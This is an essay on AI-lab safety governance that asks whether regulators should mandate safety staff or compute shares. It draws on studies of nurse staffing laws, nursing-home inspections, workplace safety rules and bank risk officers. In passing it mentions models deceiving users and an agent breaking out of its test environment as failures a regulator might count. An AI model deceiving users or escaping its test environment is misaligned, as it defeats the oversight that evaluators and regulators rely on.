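Anthropic has made the same case for measuring compute, which it calls "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). It also published an estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. EconoTimes adds that Anthropic discussed reserving compute for safety, which would work like a staffing ratio applied to compute instead of staff.

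One week is a short sample when a lab's compute use depends on occasional, very large training runs. If a new run doubled the research compute in use, the safety share would fall from 6 to 3 percent even if nobody cut safety work. Anthropic also cautions, according to IT之家, that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't directly measure the company's total safety effort. For example, a researcher who spends a month working out why a model gave a deceptive answer may use very few chips. A compute minimum could therefore push a lab to favor compute-heavy experiments over clever ones.

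Choosing the denominator is as much of a problem for compute as it is for staff. In an example disclosure from Dean and Larsen, capabilities research takes 64 percent of a company's compute, other research takes 4 percent, and classifiers that monitor for misuse take another 4 percent. The rest serves customers or sits idle. If all of the other research is safety work, the company devotes 4 percent of its total compute to safety, or 6 percent of its research compute, or 8 percent of the total if the classifiers count, which is the figure it would presumably advertise.

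Readers have already been confused by such categories. Anthropic's report contains a second compute figure, 12 percent, which EconoTimes describes as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research. Park's table lists it as safety's share within AI-led research. Park says an outside check of the compute figures would require the company to publish its category definitions along with the numbers, and someone to rerun its classifier on a random sample of the work.

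Dean and Larsen go further and want companies to log every workload with its owner, chips, code and data, describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects in each disclosure, and submit it all to an outside auditor. A company could still cheat by misclassifying projects or using chips it doesn't report. With enough extra safeguards, they argue, auditors could hold the error to about 6 percent even against determined cheating. That would be accurate enough to confirm the large cut in capabilities research they want to verify, from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent in their example. But if safety's share is only 4 or 6 percent, the error could be as large as the share itself.

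California may try a version of this anyway, through the monthly compute reports in the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. State senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on December 7, 2026, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. Focal News reports that it would apply to the five labs "moving fastest", which Becker did not name. Every quarter, the state's emergency services office would review the bill's cap on self-improvement work and its mandatory wait before a lab uses a new model internally to train others. The cost of the independent evaluators who would check the reports is undecided.

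Monthly reports would be less noisy than a one-week snapshot, and five companies reporting on the same definitions could be properly compared for the first time. It is probably wise to leave out a safety minimum until a year of these numbers is available, because a legislature that picked 10 percent today would be guessing.

Verification may not tell the public much, though. METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative to avoid helping other AI developers. Compute shares are less sensitive than research methods, but an outsider would need descriptions of individual projects to check them, and those descriptions are no less sensitive than the methods.

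### Where the people would come from

The more narrowly a mandate defines safety staff, the sooner labs run out of people to hire. In the 2025 count, 68 active organizations had about 620 full-time equivalents in technical safety, a number growing by 21 percent a year. At that rate, the field gains about 130 people in the first year, 160 in the second and 190 in the third. The lab in the example would need more than two years of the field's worldwide growth to fill its 367 posts, even if nobody else hired anyone.

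The true supply is larger than this count. The count relied mostly on organizations that describe themselves as working on safety, and commenters objected that it missed university researchers who do the same work under another name. It included 25 people at OpenAI, which suggests that it undercounted the labs too. Many machine learning engineers could also learn to do safety research. Security engineers and moderators are far easier to find, so a broad definition that included them would largely remove the shortage, but it would also make the ratio much easier to meet with people the lab already employs.

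Poaching worries me less in universities than in the institutes that check the labs.

The 2025 count found 31 people at METR, 19 at Apollo Research and 50 on the technical side of Britain's AI Security Institute, for a total of 100. One lab's 367 vacancies are more than three times that number, and frontier labs can generally outbid nonprofits and governments on pay. California's bill needs independent evaluators, and Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations, so labs hiring under a staffing mandate would be recruiting from the same small group as demand for outside checking rises.

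If the experienced people stay where they are, the lab has to hire beginners. Its 170 existing safety staff would then have more than two newcomers each to train, which would take time away from their own work. The lab might also hire people who meet the definition of safety staff but have few other qualifications, much as nursing homes have met staffing minimums with less-trained aides.

Supporters of a mandate can reply that the supply isn't fixed. The field nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025 with no law requiring anyone to hire. Many capable students and engineers may stay out because there are few junior posts and a lab can abolish a safety team at any time. A permanent minimum would make the career less risky, and universities and training programs could plan for the demand.

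This reply is convincing over five years but not very convincing over one. A gradual schedule would help. If the minimum rose by one percentage point a year and the example lab's other staff stayed level, the lab would have to hire 53 people in the first year. The field could probably supply them without depleting the institutes' staff. But the lab would need about seven years to reach 10 percent, and Claude went from leading under 1 percent of Anthropic's research work to leading 26 percent in six months.

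## What happened when laws set staffing numbers in health care and workplace safety

Governments have set staffing minimums for hospitals, nursing homes and factories for decades, so legislators considering them for AI labs have some experience to draw on. These laws usually increased staffing, but it is harder to establish whether they helped patients, and hardly anyone has measured whether they reduced workplace accidents.

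### Hospital nurses in California

In January 2004, California became the first US state to limit how many patients a hospital may assign to each nurse. The limit depends on the ward, with two patients per nurse in intensive care and five on general medical and surgical wards. Hospitals can meet it with registered nurses or with licensed vocational nurses, who have less training.

The best-known evidence for the law comes from comparing California with two states that had no such limits. *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2010) analyzed 2006 survey replies from 22,336 staff nurses at 604 hospitals, who were asked how many patients they had cared for on their last shift. Nurses on medical and surgical wards averaged 4.8 patients in California, 6.8 in New Jersey and 6.5 in Pennsylvania.

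Aiken and colleagues then linked these workloads to the records of 1.1 million surgical patients. After adjusting for patients' health and hospital type, they found that each extra patient per nurse was associated with 13 percent higher odds of dying within 30 days in California, 10 percent in New Jersey and 6 percent in Pennsylvania. They estimated that matching California's average workload would have meant 13.9 percent fewer surgical deaths in New Jersey and 10.6 percent fewer in Pennsylvania, a total of 486 fewer deaths.

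The study has no data from before the law, and Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that it can't establish cause. A hospital that can afford more nurses can probably also afford better equipment and managers, which may explain why fewer of its patients die. The link between workload and deaths also appeared in the two states without a law, so it is evidence about the effects of nurse staffing more than the effects of mandates.

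Cook, Gaynor and colleagues (2010) tested the law itself in *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2012. They followed 294 California hospitals from 2000 to 2006. Some had to hire many nurses to comply, while others already met the standard. If the law saved lives, the first group should have improved more. Their main measure was "failure to rescue", the share of patients who die after developing a complication, such as pneumonia or sepsis, that good care might have caught in time.

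| Patients per nurse before the law | Hospitals | Change in patients per nurse | Change in failure to rescue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| More than 6 | 53 | 7.06 to 4.71 | 17.7% to 15.5% |
| 5 to 6 | 94 | 5.43 to 4.27 | 17.1% to 13.9% |
| 4 to 5 | 96 | 4.57 to 3.90 | 16.8% to 12.9% |
| 4 or fewer | 51 | 3.44 to 3.45 | 16.0% to 12.7% |

The law clearly changed staffing. The worst-staffed hospitals cut nurses' workloads by a third, even though the state couldn't fine violators, only demand an "action plan." But failure to rescue (death after a treatable complication) fell everywhere, and it fell least at the hospitals that had added the most nurses.

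Cook and colleagues also used each hospital's distance from the standard in 2000 to predict how much its staffing would change, then checked whether the predicted change was associated with fewer deaths. The estimated effect of one fewer patient per nurse was almost exactly zero, but the standard error was about half a percentage point, so the data are still compatible with a reduction of one point, or roughly 6 percent of these deaths. Aiken and colleagues found an effect of about that size in Pennsylvania and a much larger one in California. The study is good evidence against a large benefit but only weak evidence against a modest one.

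Another before-and-after study, *California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Legislation*, compared California with 12 states that had no staffing law. Deaths after treatable complications, known as failure to rescue, fell more at some California hospitals than in the other states, but infections caused by medical care rose more at some California hospitals.

### What a longer look found

Researchers disagree partly because they tracked results for different lengths of time and measured different outcomes. *How do hospitals respond to input regulation?* (Raja, 2023) uses data on heart attack patients through 2008 to compare hospitals that started below the required staffing with those already above it. The law added 58 minutes of nursing time per patient per day. Heart attack patients' hospital stays became 5 percent shorter, and they didn't return to the hospital more often, which suggests that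 they recovered faster. The reduction in stays grew from 2.6 percent in the first year, too small to distinguish from chance, to 6.9 percent after three years.

Raja found no effect on deaths in the hospital, but argues that deaths are a poor measure of care on a general ward. Critically ill patients are more likely to die in intensive care, where California had required one nurse for every two patients since the 1970s. A plausible explanation for the delay is that many of the added nurses were young or newly licensed, and nurses get better with experience. A study that ended in 2006 would have measured their care while they were still learning.

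Hospitals complied by cutting beds as well as hiring. Raja found that those below the standard cut their capacity by 14 percent, or 16 beds each, and filled a larger share of the beds that remained. Together, these changes imply about 7 percent fewer patient days, so some of the improvement in the ratio came from caring for fewer people. Over a third of the extra nursing time came from vocational nurses.

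It is also unclear how many nurses the state gained. *The Labor Market Effects of California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Law* (2013) found that nurse-to-patient ratios rose substantially in hospitals' financial reports, but two national surveys showed no increase in the total number of registered nurses in California hospitals or in the hours they worked. Smaller hospitals would explain some of this difference. Hospitals may also have moved nurses between wards or recorded their hours differently.

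### Queensland's ratios

The strongest evidence for nurse ratios comes from Australia. In July 2016, the state of Queensland required 27 public hospitals to average one nurse for every four patients on medical and surgical wards during the day, and one for every seven at night. In *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality*, McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021) compared these hospitals with 28 others before the rule and two years after it took effect, using records of about 490,000 patients. Unlike Raja, they counted all deaths within 30 days, including those after discharge.

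The odds of death fell by 11 percent at the hospitals with ratios and rose by 7 percent at the comparison hospitals, though that rise could be due to chance. Each reduction of one patient per nurse was associated with 7 percent lower odds of death, 7 percent lower odds of readmission within a week and a 3 percent shorter stay. *RN4CAST Australia*, a slide presentation of the results by Aiken, McHugh and colleagues (2021), estimates that the ratios prevented 145 deaths and that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice the cost of the extra nurses.

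These results are impressive, but Queensland didn't choose the 27 hospitals at random. Only about 30 percent of nurses answered the surveys that measured staffing, and just 36 of the 55 hospitals had enough replies for a reliable figure. Queensland's health department also helped fund this evaluation of its own policy.

Relative to the comparison hospitals, the odds of death at the hospitals with ratios fell by about 17 percent (0.89 / 1.07 ≈ 0.83). If one patient fewer per nurse lowers the odds by 7 percent, staffing alone would explain that gap only if each nurse had two or three fewer patients than before. That seems like a large change, given that 21 of the 36 hospitals still had more than 4.5 patients per nurse afterwards. The margins of error are wide enough that the true gap could be smaller, but something else may also have improved at these hospitals.

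Nurse ratios probably help patients, but after a delay and by less than Aiken and colleagues' 2010 comparison suggested. Cook and colleagues offer one reason why a mandate may do less than the comparison between hospitals would predict. Well-run hospitals tend to employ more nurses, but those nurses may be effective only in combination with other things the hospital does well, which a staffing law doesn't provide.

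### Nursing homes and their inspectors

Nursing homes show more clearly how employers game a staffing rule. California and Ohio set a minimum number of nursing hours per resident per day, counting all direct care staff equally. In *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes*, Chen and Grabowski (2015) found that the minimums raised total nursing hours by 5 percent on average. McKnight's, an industry trade publication, reports that the study used more than 45,000 yearly observations of nursing homes from 1996 to 2006, including homes in states with no minimum.

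Many homes added nurse aides, who need only a few months of training, and ended up with a smaller share of professional nurses. Chen and Grabowski also found fewer indirect care staff, whose hours didn't count toward the minimum. Yet inspectors cited the homes for fewer severe failings, and some conditions that need intensive nursing improved. Residents seem to have benefited even though the homes complied in the cheapest way, presumably because helping someone eat or turn over in bed doesn't require a nursing degree.

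Until 2016, the federal government relied on nursing homes to report their own staffing for a short period around the annual inspection. It then began collecting daily payroll records. Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019) analyzed a year of these records from 15,399 homes. According to McKnight's *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*, 70 percent of homes had reported more direct care staff than their payrolls showed. Payroll data can miss overtime worked by salaried staff, but about four in five nursing home employees are paid by the hour.

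The payroll records also showed that staffing fell at weekends and rose around inspections. Grabowski describes "a return to normal after inspectors leave" in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019). Huang and Hirth had already found staffing 6.3 percent higher during inspections in Oklahoma between 2007 and 2012.

Chen and Dillender (2025) found in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* that on the peak day of an inspection, the average nursing home adds 10.2 hours of nurses' work and 6.6 hours of assistants' work. It also admits 9 percent fewer residents, and 4 percent more residents go to a hospital and return within two weeks. These last two changes improve the staffing ratio by reducing the number of residents. Nearly all of the changes disappear once the inspection ends.

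Inspection ratings are still useful to the public. Chen and Dillender estimate that a stay in a nursing home with an above-median inspection rating lowers the risk of death within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5 percent. Inspectors may therefore be able to rank homes correctly even if every home looks better than usual on inspection day. But to enforce a staffing minimum, they need to know whether each home meets it all year.

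Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that nursing homes reduce their effort after an inspection, when they know another is unlikely for months, and that residents are more likely to die during that time. Their model suggests that irregular timing would save 10 percent more lives than inspections save now, without extra inspections.

Nursing homes also adjust their staffing to how a regulator defines a violation. In 2018, Medicare's administrators began giving the lowest staffing rating to any home with seven or more days in a quarter without a registered nurse. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found that 27 percent fewer homes then reported days with no registered nurse, while 7 percent more reported days with one present for less than the required eight hours. The inspector general considered this an overall improvement, and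 it probably was, but some homes may have brought in a nurse just long enough to avoid the penalty.

### The federal minimum that never took effect

In April 2024, the US government adopted a national rule requiring nursing homes to provide at least 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day. At least 0.55 of those hours had to come from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides, and every home had to keep a registered nurse on site around the clock. The separate minimum for registered nurses would have limited the substitution that Chen and Grabowski found.

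The staffing numbers were due to take effect in stages over several years, but none did. Federal judges in Texas and Iowa struck down the main requirements in 2025. That July, Congress blocked enforcement until late 2034 in a large tax and spending law, and in December the administration repealed the staffing requirements.

Penn LDI's *The Long-Term Care Experiment Everyone is Watching* describes a March 2026 study by Werner, Chen, Coe and Olenski, which found that state minimums between 2010 and 2023 raised staffing with minimal effect on nursing homes' finances and closures. This gives some reason to doubt opponents' argument that homes couldn't find the staff and would close. Senator Ron Wyden has introduced a bill to restore the federal minimum, but the industry and Republicans strongly oppose it.

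A staffing ratio for AI labs could end the same way. The shortage of safety researchers makes a phase-in period almost unavoidable, and that would give the companies time to fight the ratio in court and in Congress before they had to hire anyone.

### Rules for workplace safety specialists

Rules in Germany and South Korea look more like a safety staffing ratio, because they require employers to have safety specialists. Germany's statutory accident insurers issue a regulation called DGUV Vorschrift 2, which puts industries into three hazard classes. Under the version that took effect in 2011, an employer with more than ten employees normally has to provide 2.5 hours of basic safety and medical support per employee per year in the most hazardous class, 1.5 hours in the middle class and half an hour in the lowest. The employer must add hours for its own risks, but the regulation doesn't set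 how many.

Company doctors and safety specialists share the basic hours, and each profession must have at least a fifth of them, so an employer can't fill the whole quota with whichever is cheaper. A revised version, which the insurers have been introducing since about 2025, extends the simpler scheme for small firms to those with up to 20 employees. It also lets people from more professions, including psychologists and biologists, qualify as safety specialists, and allows some advice by phone or video. The looser rules are partly a response to a shortage of qualified people, especially company doctors.

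These requirements are small compared with the ratios discussed for AI labs. A software company usually belongs to the lowest class, so one with 5,000 employees would need 2,500 basic hours a year, or between one and two full-time jobs. The highest class would require about eight full-time jobs, while a 10 percent ratio would require 500.

South Korea's Occupational Safety and Health Act requires a workplace with 50 to 499 workers in many manufacturing industries to appoint at least one safety manager, and a workplace with 500 or more to appoint at least two. Workplaces with fewer than 300 workers can contract the job to an outside agency, while larger ones need a safety manager who has no other duties. The minimum stays at two above 500 workers, so the required share of safety managers falls from 2 percent of the workforce at a factory with 50 workers to 0.04 percent at one with 5,000.

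There is little evidence that either rule prevents accidents. No evaluation comparable to the Queensland study seems to exist, and one would be difficult to do. Germany requires the most hours where work is most dangerous, so a simple comparison would show more safety specialists alongside more injuries. Korea's threshold of 50 workers looks more promising, because a researcher could compare factories just above and just below it. But other duties have started at the same size, including, at first, a 2022 law that punishes executives for fatal accidents. Some factories may also stay below 50 workers on purpose.

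A legal staffing requirement also achieves little if employers can ignore it. South Korea's medical law requires two nurses for every five patients, which *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality* describes as a low standard by international comparison. Only 63 percent of the country's larger hospitals met the requirement in 2013.

### Why safety specialists are harder to mandate than nurses

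Nurses provide the care that hospital studies measure. California's law added 58 minutes of nursing per patient per day, which a nurse could use to check a wound or notice a fever. A factory's safety specialist affects accidents less directly. The specialist can recommend a guard for a press that crushes hands, but the accident rate falls only if a manager buys the guard and workers leave it in place.

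Under German law, safety specialists report directly to the head of the workplace. The employer can reject a formal proposal from them but must explain why in writing.

Nurses depend on other people too, so the difference is one of degree. A nurse who spots the first signs of sepsis usually needs a doctor to act on them, and failure to rescue, the measure on which Cook and colleagues found no benefit, depends heavily on that step. Aides can help residents eat or turn over in bed without waiting for a doctor. This may be one reason even a few more aides with little training seem to have helped nursing home residents.

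AI labs employ both kinds of staff. Engineers who run the software that blocks dangerous requests, and researchers who retrain models to stop them deceiving users, change the product directly, so having more of them may well make it safer. Evaluators who test new models before release are closer to the factory's safety specialist, because their work reduces risk only if somebody delays the release or fixes the model in response to their findings. Most of the hope and doubt about staffing ratios concerns staff in the evaluators' position, and the nurse studies offer little guidance about them.

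### What carries over to AI labs

Judging by the nurse and nursing home studies, a ratio would probably raise the number of safety staff. California raised staffing without fines, and a regulator would have only a handful of frontier developers to watch. It is much less certain that labs would hire the kind of people legislators intended. Employers shifted toward cheaper and less experienced staff even though nurses need a license, which gives inspectors a clear definition of who counts. Safety researchers have no license, so a lab could more easily fill its quota with junior or relabelled employees.

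The obvious remedy is to set separate minimums for different kinds of staff, as in Germany's rule and the abandoned US one. A lab might have to include a certain number of experienced evaluators in its total. But it could still cut back on staff the law didn't cover, as nursing homes did with indirect care staff. Those might be the engineers who keep the testing software running, without whom the evaluators can't do much.

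AI labs would present almost the same reporting problem. A lab that had to prove its ratio once a year could borrow people from other teams for the count, so a regulator would need continuous payroll and project records, as well as checks at irregular times.

The size of the benefit in hospitals doesn't predict the size of the benefit in AI labs. A limit on patients per nurse also limits each nurse's workload, but a minimum ratio of safety staff to all staff doesn't do the same for a lab's evaluators. A lab that releases twice as many models with the same workforce doubles its evaluators' work without changing its ratio. For evaluators, a closer equivalent to California's rule would be a minimum number of people, or of working days, for each new model.

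Researchers could also judge the nurse laws by counting deaths among hundreds of thousands of patients, most of whom had ordinary illnesses. The disasters that most concern AI safety researchers are rare or have never happened, so nobody could run a Queensland-style study on them. A regulator could count smaller failures, such as an agent breaking out of its test environment, but a lab with more safety staff would probably find and report more of those. Cook and colleagues met a similar problem in California, where recorded bedsores became more common in the best-staffed hospitals after 2000, possibly because nurses there had got better at spotting them.

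## What risk and compliance officers changed in banks and other firms

Bank risk officers are more like an AI lab's evaluators than nurses are, because they mainly check other people's decisions. Traders and lenders earn money by taking risks. Risk officers estimate how much the bank could lose and try to persuade someone to take less risk. Most of the research concerns the chief risk officer, the executive who oversees this work across the bank.

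The findings conflict, partly because some researchers asked only whether a bank had a risk or compliance officer, while others asked how much standing the officer had.

### An index of the risk officer's standing

The most favorable evidence comes from Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They studied 72 of the largest listed US bank holding companies (parent companies that own banks), which held 78 percent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From each company's filings between 1994 and 2009, they recorded six things:

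- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- the risk officer's pay, leaving out stock and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

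They combined the six items into one index using principal component analysis, a statistical method that gives the most weight to items that tend to rise and fall together. None of the six items counts how many people worked in risk management.

Only 40 percent of the companies had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008. In 2009, fewer than half had one among their five highest-paid executives. In the later years, differences in the index therefore mostly reflect the officer's standing and the board's attention to risk.

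The main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a company's shares over the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. That loss averaged 4.7 percent a day across the sample. When the index was one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between companies), tail risk the next year was 5.4 to 13.2 percent lower, depending on the statistical model. A 4.7 percent loss would fall to between 4.1 and 4.4 percent, a modest improvement.

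Companies that scored well in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. They seemed to own fewer of the mortgage securities at the center of the crisis, but that difference disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli adjusted more flexibly for company size.

### Whether cautious banks simply hire stronger risk officers

A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also appoint a powerful risk officer, so the officer would get credit for caution that was already there. The officer's benefit could also be understated, because a bank that plans to take large risks may hire a strong officer to manage them.

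Ellul and Yerramilli studied how US banks responded to the Russian financial crisis of 1998, in which many of them lost heavily. The hardest-hit banks did not strengthen their controls the most, although that would be expected if banks matched their controls to their risks. They continued to score below other banks in the following decade. This suggests that banks have fairly fixed attitudes to risk, which complicates the main finding, because a fixed attitude could explain both a weak risk officer and large losses.

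Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting habit of caution. Tail risk still fell when the index rose. The 13.2 percent figure comes from this comparison.

But a bank's attitude to risk can also change. A new chief executive who wants less risk might promote the risk officer and sell the riskiest assets in the same year, and the promotion would look effective even if it did nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each company's index from how much *other* companies of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000, which a change in the company's own attitude can't explain. The predicted index was still associated with lower tail risk from 2001 to 2010. The association also held when they controlled for each company's tail risk in the previous two years, in case past losses were driving both the index and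 later risk.

The test using other banks assumes that nothing else happened to banks of a given size around 1999 that affected their later risk. That is questionable, because Congress loosened the limits on banks' other businesses that year, which probably mattered more to large banks than to small ones. Ellul and Yerramilli think that risk management and changes in attitude both matter in practice, and they claim only that changes in attitude can't explain the whole result.

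In supplementary tests, they split the index into the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight to see which mattered. During the crisis, lower tail risk was associated mainly with better board oversight. Over the full period, it was associated with higher pay for the officer, but neither part had a significant effect when they compared each company with itself over time. The whole index predicts risk better than its parts do, so it is hard to say which part a law should require.

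### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied whom banks' risk officers reported to. They collected information on 372 US banks at the end of 2006 and knew the reporting line for 85 of them. They compared the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, adjusting for size, capital, types of business and other features of the board.

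The 85 banks lost an average of 26 percent. Those whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did about 24 percentage points better than banks with neither reporting line, while those whose officer reported to the chief executive did about 28 points worse. Aebi and colleagues argue that a chief executive pursuing growth has different priorities from a risk officer, and that risk gets too little attention when the officer reports to the chief executive.

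These differences are very large, but they come from very few banks. Only seven of the 85 had an officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. If one of those six had lost 60 points more than the others for some unrelated reason, that alone would have lowered the group's average by 10 points. Aebi and colleagues used reporting lines from before the crisis, so the crash can't have caused them. But they acknowledge that other differences between the banks might explain the result, and they found no equivalent of Ellul and Yerramilli's test to rule this out.

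High rank alone did not protect the banks. A chief risk officer's seat on the executive board made no significant difference to returns. All six officers who reported to the chief executive had such a seat.

Having a risk committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, but each meeting per year was associated with returns almost 5 points higher. At those rates, a committee had to meet seven times a year before its bank did better than one with no committee, and the average committee met about four times. Only about 20 of the banks had a risk committee, so the threshold of seven is a rough estimate. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if some committees existed mainly for show.

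### Banks that took more risk after appointing a risk officer

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) reached a much less reassuring conclusion in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, which tracked the derivatives held by the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a currency, a share price or whether a borrower repays a loan.

Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds of derivatives, according to the University of Toronto, where Pernell teaches. These were swaps, credit derivatives and options traded privately instead of on an exchange. The same banks were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer. JPMorgan promoted a chief risk officer in 2002, and by 2008 the assets underlying its credit derivatives had grown more than twentyfold.

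Pernell and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that risk officers had an agenda of their own. Risk managers became important in the turbulent 1980s, then lost influence in the boom of the 1990s, when few people feared a catastrophe. To show they were still useful, they began to claim they could raise profits for a given amount of risk. When regulators became stricter after the scandals of the early 2000s, chief executives promoted these experts to show that they took risk seriously. The new officers saw derivatives as a way to bring the bank's risk "up to the edge of allowable limits", Pernell said in a statement from the American Sociological Association.

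The other reason involves what psychologists call moral licensing, people's tendency to behave worse after doing something that makes them feel virtuous. Pernell and colleagues think organizations can do something similar. Once a bank had appointed a senior person to manage risk, managers on the trading desks felt less need to police themselves.

Appointing a risk officer can weaken a check the bank already had. A manager who used to reject any deal whose worst outcome she couldn't work out may start sending such deals to the risk officer, assuming that somebody will object if they're too dangerous. But the risk officer sees hundreds of deals and may know less about each one than she does.

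A risk office can do more harm than good if it makes managers much less careful. Suppose managers catch a share *m* of bad deals and the risk office catches a share *c* of those they miss, so the share that gets through is (1 − *m*)(1 − *c*). To use invented numbers, if managers catch 60 percent on their own, 40 percent get through. Adding a risk office that catches half of those cuts this to 20 percent, if managers stay as careful as before. If they relax and catch only 30 percent, 35 percent get through, so most of the benefit is gone. If they catch less than 20 percent, more than 40 percent get through, and the bank would have been safer without the risk office.

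However, Pernell and colleagues inferred from the banks' holdings that managers had relaxed, and nobody observed it. Pernell says the appointments probably encouraged it. Another possible explanation is that banks decided to move into complicated derivatives and then hired somebody who understood them. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations tended to have stronger risk management, which fits that explanation. Use of futures and forwards didn't increase, so it is less likely that banks with risk officers simply used more derivatives of every kind, but a bank planning to use credit derivatives would still have had good reason to hire an expert in them first.

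It is also unclear how well derivatives measure danger. A bank can use one contract to offset the risk of another, and the total value of the underlying assets counts both. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, banks that traded more derivatives had slightly lower tail risk, although the difference was too small to matter much. JPMorgan's growth is also weak evidence, because the whole credit derivatives market expanded rapidly in those years.

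Canada doesn't fit easily either. Many Canadian banks appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but got into much less trouble with derivatives. Pernell calls this a puzzle and wonders whether Canadian risk officers had a different professional agenda or whether chief executives and investors restrained them. Either explanation would mean that the effect of appointing a specialist depends heavily on what the specialist and the people around them think the job is for.

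The two sets of findings are compatible. Pernell and colleagues mainly compared banks that had a risk officer with banks that didn't, while Ellul and Yerramilli's index also measures the officer's importance and the board's attention. A bank could respond to regulators by creating the position and still fall well short of a high score on the index.

### When the law made banks appoint them

All of these studies cover periods when banks mostly chose their own arrangements. Rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed in response to the financial crisis, took away some of that choice. Listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets had to create a separate board risk committee. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer who reported to both the committee and the chief executive. The companies had until 2015 to comply.

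*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) is the closest thing in banking to a test of a staffing mandate. It compared the banks that had to change with similar banks that had met the requirements before the law passed, much as Cook and colleagues had done with California's hospitals. It measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day.

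| Requirement | Banks that had to change | Banks that already complied | Effect on risk |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Risk committee | 14 | 38 | None detected |
| Chief risk officer | 4 | 19 | Higher in the main test, but not when the crisis years are left out |

Risk fell at nearly every kind of bank after 2010, as expected once the crisis had passed. It fell no further at the banks that had to create a committee. At the four that had to appoint an officer, risk ended up higher than expected from the comparison, by an amount equal to 23 percent of the typical level.

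That increase is probably misleading. Risk had risen more during the crisis at the banks that already had a risk officer, so it had further to fall afterwards. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the difference was no longer significant. Four banks are also too few to support a firm conclusion.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, which should be alike apart from the legal requirement. They again found no effect from the committees. They couldn't repeat this comparison for risk officers because only three usable banks were close enough to $50 billion. The later journal version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, by Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, also found no evidence that either requirement changed bank risk.

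The word "risk" appeared an average of 170 times in a bank's annual filing in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. But the increase was no greater at the banks that had to create a committee or appoint an officer.

One explanation is that banks filled the position without giving its holder any power. Another is that the new officers reviewed their banks' risks and found them too high in some cases and too low in others, which would leave the average unchanged. JPMorgan's experience at least shows that the required structure can't prevent every failure. The bank had both a board risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion on trades run from London in 2012, as Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out.

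The mandate may also have changed less than it appeared to. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted only executives with the word "risk" in their title. Ellul and Yerramilli also counted executives with other titles, such as chief credit officer, if their responsibilities covered the whole company, which is why they found a chief risk officer at every bank by 2008. Some banks that "appointed" an officer under the new rules may therefore have given a new title to someone already doing much of the job. If so, Balasubramanyan and colleagues' study is weak evidence about risk officers, though it is fairly good evidence that a mandate can achieve little when firms can satisfy it with a title.

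The study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, because only 14 banks had to add committees and share prices move for many other reasons.

### Assigning responsibility outside banking

Specialists seem to have done more good in workplace diversity, where their success was easy to count. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly studied 708 private US workplaces between 1971 and 2002 and found that goals and timetables did more than training to increase the number of women and minority managers. They combined each employer's yearly workforce reports to the federal government with a survey of when it had adopted various diversity programs, to see how the mix of managers changed after a program began.

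Mentoring had modest effects. The broadest gains followed when employers made someone responsible for results, through a plan with goals, a diversity committee or dedicated diversity staff. Training and mentoring also worked better in workplaces that had done this.

Employers chose when to adopt these measures, so a company that had become serious about diversity might have appointed staff and promoted more women at the same time. Some programs worked better at federal contractors, which the government required to have affirmative action plans. This makes it harder to attribute all the results to employers' enthusiasm, although contractors also risked losing government business.

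Making a specialist responsible helped here, although Pernell and colleagues think it made bank managers careless. The most likely reason for the difference is that a diversity officer can't quietly take over the task. Department heads still decide whom to promote, and anyone can count the results a year later. A trading manager who leaves risk to the risk officer may look successful for years, because the losses come rarely and all at once. In this respect, dangerous capabilities in an AI model are much more like the bank's losses than like promotions.

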